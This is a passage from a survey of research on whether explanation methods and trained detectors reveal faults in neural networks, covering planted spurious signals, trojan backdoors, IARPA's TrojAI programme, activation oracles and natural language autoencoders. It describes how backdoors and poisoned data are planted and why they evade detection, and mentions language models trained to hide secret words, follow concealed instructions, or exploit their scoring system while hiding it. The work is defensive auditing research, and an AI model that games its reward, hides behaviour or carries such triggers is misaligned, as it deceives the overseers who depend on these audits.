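The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity doesn't make an attribution method informative about small changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is not quite right because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. Taimeskhanov and Garreau reject completeness as too restrictive but keep linearity.

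The theorem applies to FastSHAP to the extent that FastSHAP approximates Shapley values. It doesn't cover L2X's selections, Stalder and colleagues' masks or TCAV, but that doesn't make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that, for most methods that alter the input, nobody has established mathematically when they work. TCAV has one advantage because it relies on gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature.

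The theorem also leaves open whether attributions find faults in networks trained in practice, which may behave more regularly than its worst cases. It doesn't cast doubt on a fault that a reviewer has confirmed by ablation, because that evidence comes from the target's own outputs. If covering the tag changes the diagnosis in hundreds of images, the classifier depends on the tag, even if the attribution gave it a high score for a bad reason.

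*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on extremely simple functions if some of the features are correlated. This result isn't limited to complete and linear methods. The paper also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where individual scores fail, which suggests scoring the tag as a whole instead of pixel by pixel.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies a wider range of methods for data in tables. Someone who sees a model's output for one input, along with an explanation, can ask which models are consistent with both. The explanation counts as informative if it makes this set of models less complex, as measured by how well the set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and so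 are SHAP scores if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as limits on the model's slopes and curvature or on the depth of the tree.

This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable for small changes, because the two results answer different questions. A gradient correctly gives the slope at one point, but without a limit on curvature, the function can bend immediately afterwards, so the slope can't be used to infer the model's output for the next patient. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for a region around the input. They doubt that these explanations would satisfy the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

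Their result is about a recipient who has to take the explanation as given. A developer who can run the target is in a much better position than an outsider, who may receive explanations that the model's owner has manipulated to look harmless while barely changing the model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how an outsider might check for this. Their auditor receives a random sample of inputs with the model's outputs and explanations. Each explanation describes the model's behaviour in a small region around one input, so the auditor needs other inputs from that region for comparison. If the region contains one input in a million, a sample of a million will include about one. With many features, the regions are often far smaller, and the number of queries becomes unmanageable. Their analysis doesn't cover Shapley values, which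 have no clear region. For the methods it covers, they conclude that the auditor needs fuller access to the model, such as its parameters or training data.

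## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

Theory sets limits for the worst case, but only experiments can show how often explanations catch faults in networks that people train in practice. These experiments need models with known faults, which researchers usually make by altering the training data so that a network learns to rely on something irrelevant. They confirm that the network relies on it, then check whether an explanation reveals this.

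Most of these experiments tested attributions computed from scratch for each image, not trained explainers. The results are still relevant to trained explainers, because some learn to reproduce the same kind of score. FastSHAP, for example, learns to estimate Shapley values, so we shouldn't expect it to expose a fault that exact Shapley values would miss.

### Making a fault and checking that the network learned it

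*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to plant a good fault in a text classifier. The network has to learn the fault, so the irrelevant signal must be simpler or more reliable than the proper rule and must appear in enough examples. The fault should also look natural. Earlier researchers had inserted the word "text" at random places in positive film reviews and "video" in negative ones. This made the sentences ungrammatical, and anyone who read a few could have found the fault without an explanation.

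Idahl and colleagues deleted every negative example containing the word "movie", so the word appeared only in positive ones. A network trained on the remaining data was right on only 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie", no better than guessing. It had clearly learned the false rule that "movie" signals praise, although no single training sentence looked odd.

Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so a small random sample may well include no sentence with it. The explanations for the other sentences don't reveal the problem. Idahl and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for showing people only inputs that contain the fault, because a reviewer who doesn't know the fault can't select inputs that way.

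Some researchers vary the strength of the fault. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a series of classifiers, each trained with a coloured block added to a different share of the images, from 0% to 100%. Each category has its own colour. As the share rises, the classifier relies more on the block, so a good explanation should give less importance to the real content. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar test of a method that traces decisions to regions of the training images. As a planted patch became more common in training, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

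Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. A planted signal is usually a single object closely tied to one category, whereas the clues that identified the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays were spread over most of the image. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, note that planting tends to create unusually strong associations. A method that finds planted faults may therefore still miss natural ones, though a method that misses a strong, visible planted fault is unlikely to find a weaker natural one.

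### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four kinds of fault.

For the first fault, the researchers pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could then tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

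They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. They also tried a more lenient ideal, based on each method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98. One of them, VarGrad, rose from 0.075 to 0.98, the highest score, so the choice of ideal map matters a good deal. Most methods put substantial weight on the background under either comparison, which would give a reviewer who expected to see the bird a reason to investigate.

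The attributions were much less useful for mislabelled training examples. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. For a given image, they compared the attribution maps from a network trained with the right label and one trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This isn't surprising, because a network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still be responding to the dog. An attribution shows where the evidence is in the image, but not why that evidence leads the network to answer "bird".

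The third fault imitates a software error that resets part of a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of an ImageNet network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Resetting the top layer alone ruins the network's answers, so a faithful map should change immediately. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods stayed almost the same until the resets reached the lower layers.

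These methods pass a score backwards through the network, as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but change the rules, for example by discarding negative values. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that the calculation converges to a matrix of rank one. This means the lower layers turn any scores from the upper layers into nearly the same pattern, only stronger or weaker, so the resulting map can't show what the upper layers have learned.

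The last test used unfamiliar inputs. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. With plain gradients, the visual similarity was 0.70, 0.70 and 0.57 respectively, but the correlation between the maps' pixel rankings was almost exactly zero.

The failures on the other three faults matter less than the success on backgrounds. Idahl and colleagues point out that a network with reset parameters gives wrong answers, so ordinary accuracy measurements expose it. Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs also tend to reduce accuracy on a properly labelled test set. But a network that has learned the backgrounds passes any test in which the birds are still in the sky, so this is the fault for which an explanation is most needed. In this experiment, though,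 the researchers already knew to look at the background.

### A hospital tag, stripes and blur

Two years later, a team that again included Kim studied reviewers who don't know what to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. The team's experiments covered sorting hand X-rays into five categories of bone age, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying ten breeds of dog.

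The researchers planted three signals, each in a separate set of networks: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the bone-age task, the signal always appeared with the category "pre-puberty".

To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they defined a spurious score. For signal $c$ and its category $j$, it is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

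where $f(x)$ is the category the network chooses for an image without the signal and $f(x+c)$ is its choice after the researchers add the signal. Suppose the network puts 160 untagged X-rays in categories other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 144 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every category.

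They then used SSIM to make three comparisons:

- **Known signal.** They compared the spurious network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal.** They compared the two networks' maps of images without the tag. A high score is bad, because nothing in the spurious network's map would alert a reviewer.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' maps of tagged images. A high score is bad, because the normal network would look as if it relied on the tag. In a variant, they compared the normal network's map with the ideal map.

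The table shows the results for bone age. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. As a rule of thumb, the researchers call a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high.

| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
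| Tag: unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. With plain gradients, the spurious network's maps scored 0.65 for similarity to the ideal, and the normal network's maps scored 0.56. On dog breeds, the normal network's maps scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the spurious network. A reviewer could therefore learn very little from a bright tag about whether the network used it. Some of the similarity may come from large areas that are dark in every map, which would raise all the scores and make the methods look less selective than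 they are.

Guided Backpropagation has the best score on the known tag and the worst on false alarms. This fits the 2020 finding that its maps barely depend on a network's upper layers. A method that tends to trace whatever is visible in the picture will highlight the tag for every network, including those that don't rely on it.

### When the reviewer has never seen the signal

The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the methods do not reveal the fault when the reviewer sees only untagged images, but three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. Those scores count as weak similarity, so the spurious network's maps did differ from the normal network's.

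The difference wouldn't help the engineer in their example, who has one network and no normal copy to compare it with. Two separately trained networks would probably produce somewhat different maps even if both were sound. A map of an untagged image also can't highlight a tag, so at most it could look odd in some other way, and the reviewer would have to work out why. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), covered in the next section, tests whether a trained classifier can use such differences.

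This comparison also groups together all reviewers who don't suspect the tag, whether or not their images contain it. Reviewers who see tagged images, as anyone browsing the pre-puberty X-rays in the altered training set would, have a better chance of noticing the tag. The similarity scores can't show whether they would notice it, so the researchers also ran a user study, which a later section covers.

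Blur was a problem even when the researchers knew about it. The maps scored between 0.13 and 0.21 against an ideal map of the blurred background. Another table in the appendix, apparently of the same comparison, gives 0.49 to 0.92, so these numbers are less certain than those for the tag. Even a perfect map might not help, because it would highlight the background without showing that the blur matters. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar problem with real medical images. Networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans using differences that people can't see, so a reviewer may look at the signal without recognising it.

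### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. For the ordinary concepts, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The researchers added the three planted signals as further concepts, with 325 images for each.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it struggled with blur even then. It raised fewer false alarms than the attribution methods, since the normal networks showed no reliance on the planted signals. But if a reviewer tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the joints, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious networks' scores from the normal networks' scores, so the reviewer would see no sign that a network also relied on a tag.

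ACE, which cuts images into segments and proposes its own concepts, should help with this. When Adebayo and colleagues tried several ways of segmenting the images, the tag was a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and segmentation didn't work for stripes or blur. With many tagged images, that might still be enough for ACE to group the tag segments into a concept, but they didn't report whether it did.

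They also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the network's error on a given input. For a tagged X-ray, the spurious network's most influential examples were more often tagged as well. A reviewer could notice this, but only by starting from a tagged X-ray. A common quality check for this method counts how many of the most influential examples share the input's category. The check was misleading here, because the spurious networks scored better on it than the normal ones. In a network that identifies pre-puberty by the tag, a tagged pre-puberty X-ray will naturally be linked to other pre-puberty X-rays.

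### Attributions that follow brightness

A network trained on data in which a tag has no connection with the answer is the best control for these experiments. The normal networks in the bone-age task had learned from images without the planted tag, so their maps may have highlighted it partly because it was new to them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated these possibilities with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

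- confounded, with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each;
- clean, with no watermarks.

The confounded networks had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both, so only the confounded networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog.

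Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for the same images without it, whichever data the network had learned from. Whether the test image had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. The confounded networks had slightly higher ratios on average than the balanced ones, but the difference is far too small to identify a faulty network from its maps. The clean networks, which were trained without watermarks, had the highest ratios.

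Reversing how brightness is stored changed the results, even though the pictures stayed the same. When Clark and colleagues trained and tested networks with 0 for white and 1 for black, instead of the usual reverse, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did so too for two of the three kinds of training data.

The formula for Integrated Gradients may explain this. It multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a reference, which is often zero. A bright watermark pixel might have a value of 0.9 in the usual encoding and 0.1 in the reversed one, and with a reference of zero, these values are also the multipliers. A reference image of zeros is black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one, so here too the result depends on the choice of replacement.

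A second experiment with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles had similar results. Clark and colleagues made half the animals darker and half the vehicles brighter, and networks trained on these pictures learned to rely on lightness. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave scores that responded to both darkening and brightening, but only in networks for which lightness was a clue.

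Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow how much a feature stands out. Their evidence is strong on whether attributions reveal spurious signals, but weaker on whether they faithfully show what influenced the output. A balanced network may have to process the watermark to detect the fur underneath, so its output could depend on the watermark. The clean networks' AUC also fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark affected their outputs. The maps may be partly right about what influenced the output and still be useless for telling a sound network from a faulty one. The experiments also used only one type of network and each method's default settings.

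### Trojans, and triggers that are missing from the data

The tag and the watermark appear in many training images, but some faults appear only when a rare feature is present. Researchers imitate these with trojans, which are planted faults that make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input.

Casper and colleagues planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier. Four had small pictures as triggers, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were triggered by the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar pattern. For the other four, they relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object, such as labelling photographs with a fork in them "cicada". The small pictures worked in 92% to 98% of test images and the styles in 82% to 100%, but the natural objects worked in only 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by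 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers altered only one training image in 3,000 for each trigger, which was either a small picture or a style. Even a reviewer who could examine the altered training data would have a 72% chance of missing a given trigger in a random sample of 1,000 images. An ordinary test set might not contain the trigger, in which case no attribution could reveal it.

Casper and colleagues first gave 16 attribution methods an advantage by testing them on 100 images that contained small-picture triggers. They measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods, including LIME, did somewhat better than the detector on average. Occlusion is a simple form of ablation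 that covers one region of the image at a time and records the change in the network's output. Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations.

### Generating the trigger from scratch

Feature synthesis methods generate images, or patches to paste into images, that push the network towards a chosen answer. They don't need a dataset that contains the trigger. If the network has learned to answer "cicada" whenever an image contains a fork, the most effective patches may look like forks.

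Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own with 1,000 people. Each group of 100 saw images from either one method or all nine, and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought average accuracy above 50%, and none worked for the style trojans. Using all nine together gave the best average, but not by a statistically significant margin. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did worse at the task than people.

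The task was also easier than a real search. The researchers generated images for the category they knew the trojan affected, and the correct trigger was always among the options. A reviewer of a real ImageNet classifier would have to consider 1,000 categories without a list of triggers.

One of the new methods, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of natural images for patches that make the network misclassify pictures. It also found faults that nobody had planted. In a smaller ImageNet classifier, pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope made the network label it "carton", and pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle made it choose "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these mistakes to biases in the training data. For example, the training images presumably show cats in cartons more often than on envelopes.

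### Where the experiments agree

The image experiments all show that visible features attract high attribution scores even when the network doesn't rely on them. As controls, Adebayo and colleagues compared spurious networks with normal ones, Clark and colleagues compared three kinds of training data, and Casper and colleagues used an edge detector. The 2020 study controlled for this problem less well, because it compared the background maps with an ideal rather than with the maps of a network that had learned to ignore the background. Its success with the sky and bamboo may therefore partly reflect which parts of the pictures stood out.

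They also agree that an explanation is much more useful when the reviewer chooses the right image and asks about the right category. Adebayo and colleagues advise reviewers who suspect a visible signal to explain images that contain it, and to ask about the category associated with it. An explanation of why a tagged X-ray is not "late puberty" could miss the tag, even if the network uses the tag to identify pre-puberty.

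But a reviewer who knows that much doesn't need the explanation. In each of these studies, the researchers confirmed the fault by changing the inputs. They added a tag, removed the animals from the pictures or tested the network on data with a different pattern of watermarks. These checks distinguish faulty networks from sound ones far better than the maps do. The experiments also give little support for using attributions as a guide to what to check. A map of a tagged image often highlights the tag, but it is likely to highlight other prominent features too, and the reviewer would have to test each of them.

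Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted confounding signals in a chest X-ray task and got a more favourable result. The studies differ too much in methods and measures to support a single detection rate for attributions.

### Experiments on trained explainers

Few experiments combine a planted fault with a trained explainer. *Learn to Rank* does so with a retrained sunglasses classifier, but provides only example maps as results. Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, INVASE and REAL-X on artificial datasets that had no planted fault, but for which the features that mattered were known. REAL-X selected 94% to 98% of those features, compared with 79% to 81% for L2X and 80% to 86% for INVASE. The explainers' own performance scores didn't reflect these omissions. On one dataset, INVASE's predictor had a higher AUC than REAL-X's (0.803 compared with 0.782), although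 only REAL-X reliably found the deciding feature.

The clearest positive result comes from language models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests explainers that learn to describe a model's activations in words from which the activations can be reconstructed. The target models were 12 altered versions of four language models. Each altered version had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The explainers had trained only on the original models, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. They named one of the other models' secret words at no more than 2.8% of positions.

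The explainer can't have produced this result just by repeating the text the target was reading or guessing from it, because the user's message was the same for all three versions of a model and the explanations still named different words. The explainer also has an advantage over TCAV because it didn't need a list of suspected words. However, most of the explanations don't mention the secret, so a reviewer who didn't already know it would have to pick it out from everything else in them.

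A model that always hints at a word probably represents that word much of the time, but a behaviour with a rare trigger may leave no such trace until the trigger appears. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites two findings on a related method, in which a language model describes its own acquired behaviour. Models can sometimes do this even when the training examples never state the behaviour, but their ability is severely limited when the behaviour depends on a narrow trigger.

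## Networks that flag faulty models automatically

In the experiments with planted faults, explanations of faulty and sound networks often looked too similar for a reviewer to tell them apart. A trained detector might still be able to, because it can learn differences too faint or scattered for people to notice. Researchers have built detectors that take heat maps, parameters, written responses or the activations of language models as input. Some only classify a model as faulty or sound, while others also describe the fault in words.

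### Training a classifier on explanations

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of explanation maps using a similarity score and concluded that explanations wouldn't reveal an unknown fault if the reviewer saw only images without the spurious signal. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues asked whether a classifier could learn to identify explanations from faulty networks.

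They used two collections of computer-generated images of shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a signal in one category of each. The signal was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all from different random starting points. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using explanations for new images. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

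The study covered heat maps from Integrated Gradients, lists of the most influential training examples, and a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations.

| Images and signal | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
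| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

These accuracies are for single explanations, but a reviewer can collect many from the same network. If the classifier were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 11 images would be right about 99% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since maps from one network tend to share quirks.

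The hardest test used images that lacked the signal and came from categories that had never had it. The classifier still identified the faulty networks from their heat maps with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.00 on 3dshapes, but only 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing suspicious in the 3dshapes maps. Explanations can therefore contain information about a fault that the reviewer has never seen, even if the reviewer can't recognize that information.

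The study also casts doubt on the similarity scores behind the earlier conclusion. Cardozo and colleagues simulated two sets of heat maps, one from an ideal explainer and one of pure noise. The classifier's accuracy was 0.82 on the ideal maps and 0.51 on the noise. The two sets scored 0.991 and 0.996 on the measure Adebayo and colleagues used for unknown signals, so that measure could hardly distinguish an ideal explainer from noise.

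It is less clear what the classifier learned. Even with ideal maps, its accuracy was only 0.49 on images from other categories without the signal, because a network that relies on a stripe should process those images the same way as a normal network. Yet with the real maps on 3dshapes, accuracy was almost perfect on the same kind of image. The classifier must have detected something other than importance assigned to the signal, probably a side effect of training on altered pictures that a natural fault might not produce.

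Each classifier was also tested on the same signal it had learned from, in the same place and on the same simple shapes. A developer who already knows a fault that well could test the suspect network for it directly. The method would be much more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise a network that relied on hospital tags, but these results don't show that it can.

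### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

A detector for unknown faults should ideally need no examples of them. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a simple design that uses only normal networks for comparison. They trained 12 image classifiers on ImageNet with the same settings but different random starting points. For a suspect network $f$ and an image $x$, the anomaly score is

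$$A(f,x)=\frac{\text{average distance from the suspect's map to the 12 normal maps}}{\text{average distance between pairs of normal maps}}$$

If the suspect's map is 0.45 from the normal maps on average, and the normal maps are 0.30 from each other, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 images and flagged a network if its average was higher than every normal network's. Their distance measure matches human judgements of visual similarity fairly well, so the score roughly measures how unusual the maps would look to a person.

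They applied it to 24 abnormal networks. The table shows how many were flagged with each of four methods. Caricatures are synthetic images that exaggerate what one layer of a network responds to in a picture.

| Abnormality | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
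| Trained to resist misleading pixel changes | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Trojan | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Category number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One category missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector did best on the abnormalities in the first three rows, most of which also lower ordinary accuracy noticeably. For example, networks trained on noisy images classified at most 40% of normal test images correctly, which is reason enough to reject them without an explanation. The trojans lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and no method was reliable for both trojans and printed category numbers. Because the rule compares networks with only 12 normal ones, it would also flag a new normal network at least about one time in 13.

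Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six trojans from ordinary images. But when Denain and Steinhardt used its anomaly scores to find images containing the trigger that made a trojaned network misbehave, the scores separated them from images without the trigger almost perfectly (AUC 0.94 to 0.99). The maps became abnormal when the trigger was in the picture, so the detector's main problem was a lack of suitable images.

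The two studies differ in their images as well as their detectors, so they can't show exactly why one was more successful. A plausible reading is that subtle faults change a network's explanations, but not by enough to stand out from the normal variation between networks. A detector would then need examples of the fault to learn in advance which changes matter.

### Trojan detectors and the TrojAI programme

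The largest test of automated detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and aimed to detect trojans planted in finished networks, without needing control over the training data. Research teams built the detectors, and separate teams tested them on networks the builders hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies.

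Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a network's parameters without running the network. It is fast, and it worked best on small networks when the detector had a reference set for comparison. In large networks, the changes caused by a trojan become too small to detect among the other parameters.

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the misbehaviour, much like the feature synthesis methods that Casper and colleagues tested. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. A reviewer can check a recovered trigger by adding it to new inputs and seeing whether the model misbehaves. The report includes in this group a detector from SRI International that looks for anomalies in a network's attribution and attention patterns.

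Some networks had trojans that nobody had planted, because they had learned a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit this shortcut in the same way as a deliberate trigger. This makes sabotage harder to prove, but it helps with screening, because a detector built for sabotage may also find accidental faults that a developer would want to know about.

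The programme also found that detectors that work on images often fail on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods to each new domain. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain it was gone. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

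Another way to check a language model is to compare its responses with those of the model it was built from. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for signs that someone has poisoned the training data, such as a word that appears suspiciously often. In a test on 48 clean models, repeated with three random seeds, the detector raised four false alarms in 144 checks. Three of them concerned one model, which used the word "record" in at least 89 of 90 responses, although the original model never did. The model had learned the word from a harmless training task, which the detector could not distinguish from poisoning. The false-alarm rate was only 2.8%, but if one model in 100 were poisoned, nearly three quarters of the flags would be false.

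### Language models that read activations

Detectors that answer in words could make false alarms easier to sort out, because a reviewer can test a specific claim. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the basic method, LatentQA, in 2024. They gave a language model hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second model to use those activations to answer questions, such as what tone the assistant was using. They knew the right answers because the instructions were in their dataset.

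Karvonen and colleagues extended this training in 2025 with activation oracles, which also learn to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The full training set has about a million examples, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B takes only about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. All the training activations come from the original model, but the oracle must then find faults in altered versions it has never encountered.

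In one test, 20 altered models hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. In another, the models followed a concealed instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. In two of three such tests, the oracle matched or beat the best text-only method, which simply had the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is".

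Questioning a model directly can work far better than having an oracle read its activations, if the model isn't hiding anything. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle their activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. With the open models, the oracle got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for an untrained model in the same role. The models trained this way answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about those facts correctly.

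Activation oracles also tend to give an answer even when they have little evidence, and they are often wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a reviewer learns nothing they couldn't learn by reading the text. Testing oracles on secrets that never appear in the text avoids this problem.

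### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

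$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

A description can help rebuild an activation even if some of its details are false. For instance, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

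They also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system and hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator found the root cause more often with the descriptions than without them. The news site Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12% to 15% with the descriptions and under 3% for the alternatives. That is a large improvement, but the investigator still missed the cause at least 85% of the time.

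In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) checked whether the descriptions contain anything the model couldn't report itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the questions. With almost every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the activations contained information that the model didn't use in its answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone.

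Longer training doesn't always make it easier to find faults. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at rebuilding activations but became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem. They got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Rewarding true statements briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

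A reviewer who has the original model can also describe only what changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's and puts the difference into words. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. On a test of detecting harmful training, the method did better than one that uses only the models' text, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

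### Training altered models to describe themselves

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, worked with changes to a model's parameters. They made 4,760 altered versions of a language model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be added to any of these versions, to make the version name its own topic. For altered models $M_1,\dots,M_n$, training minimises

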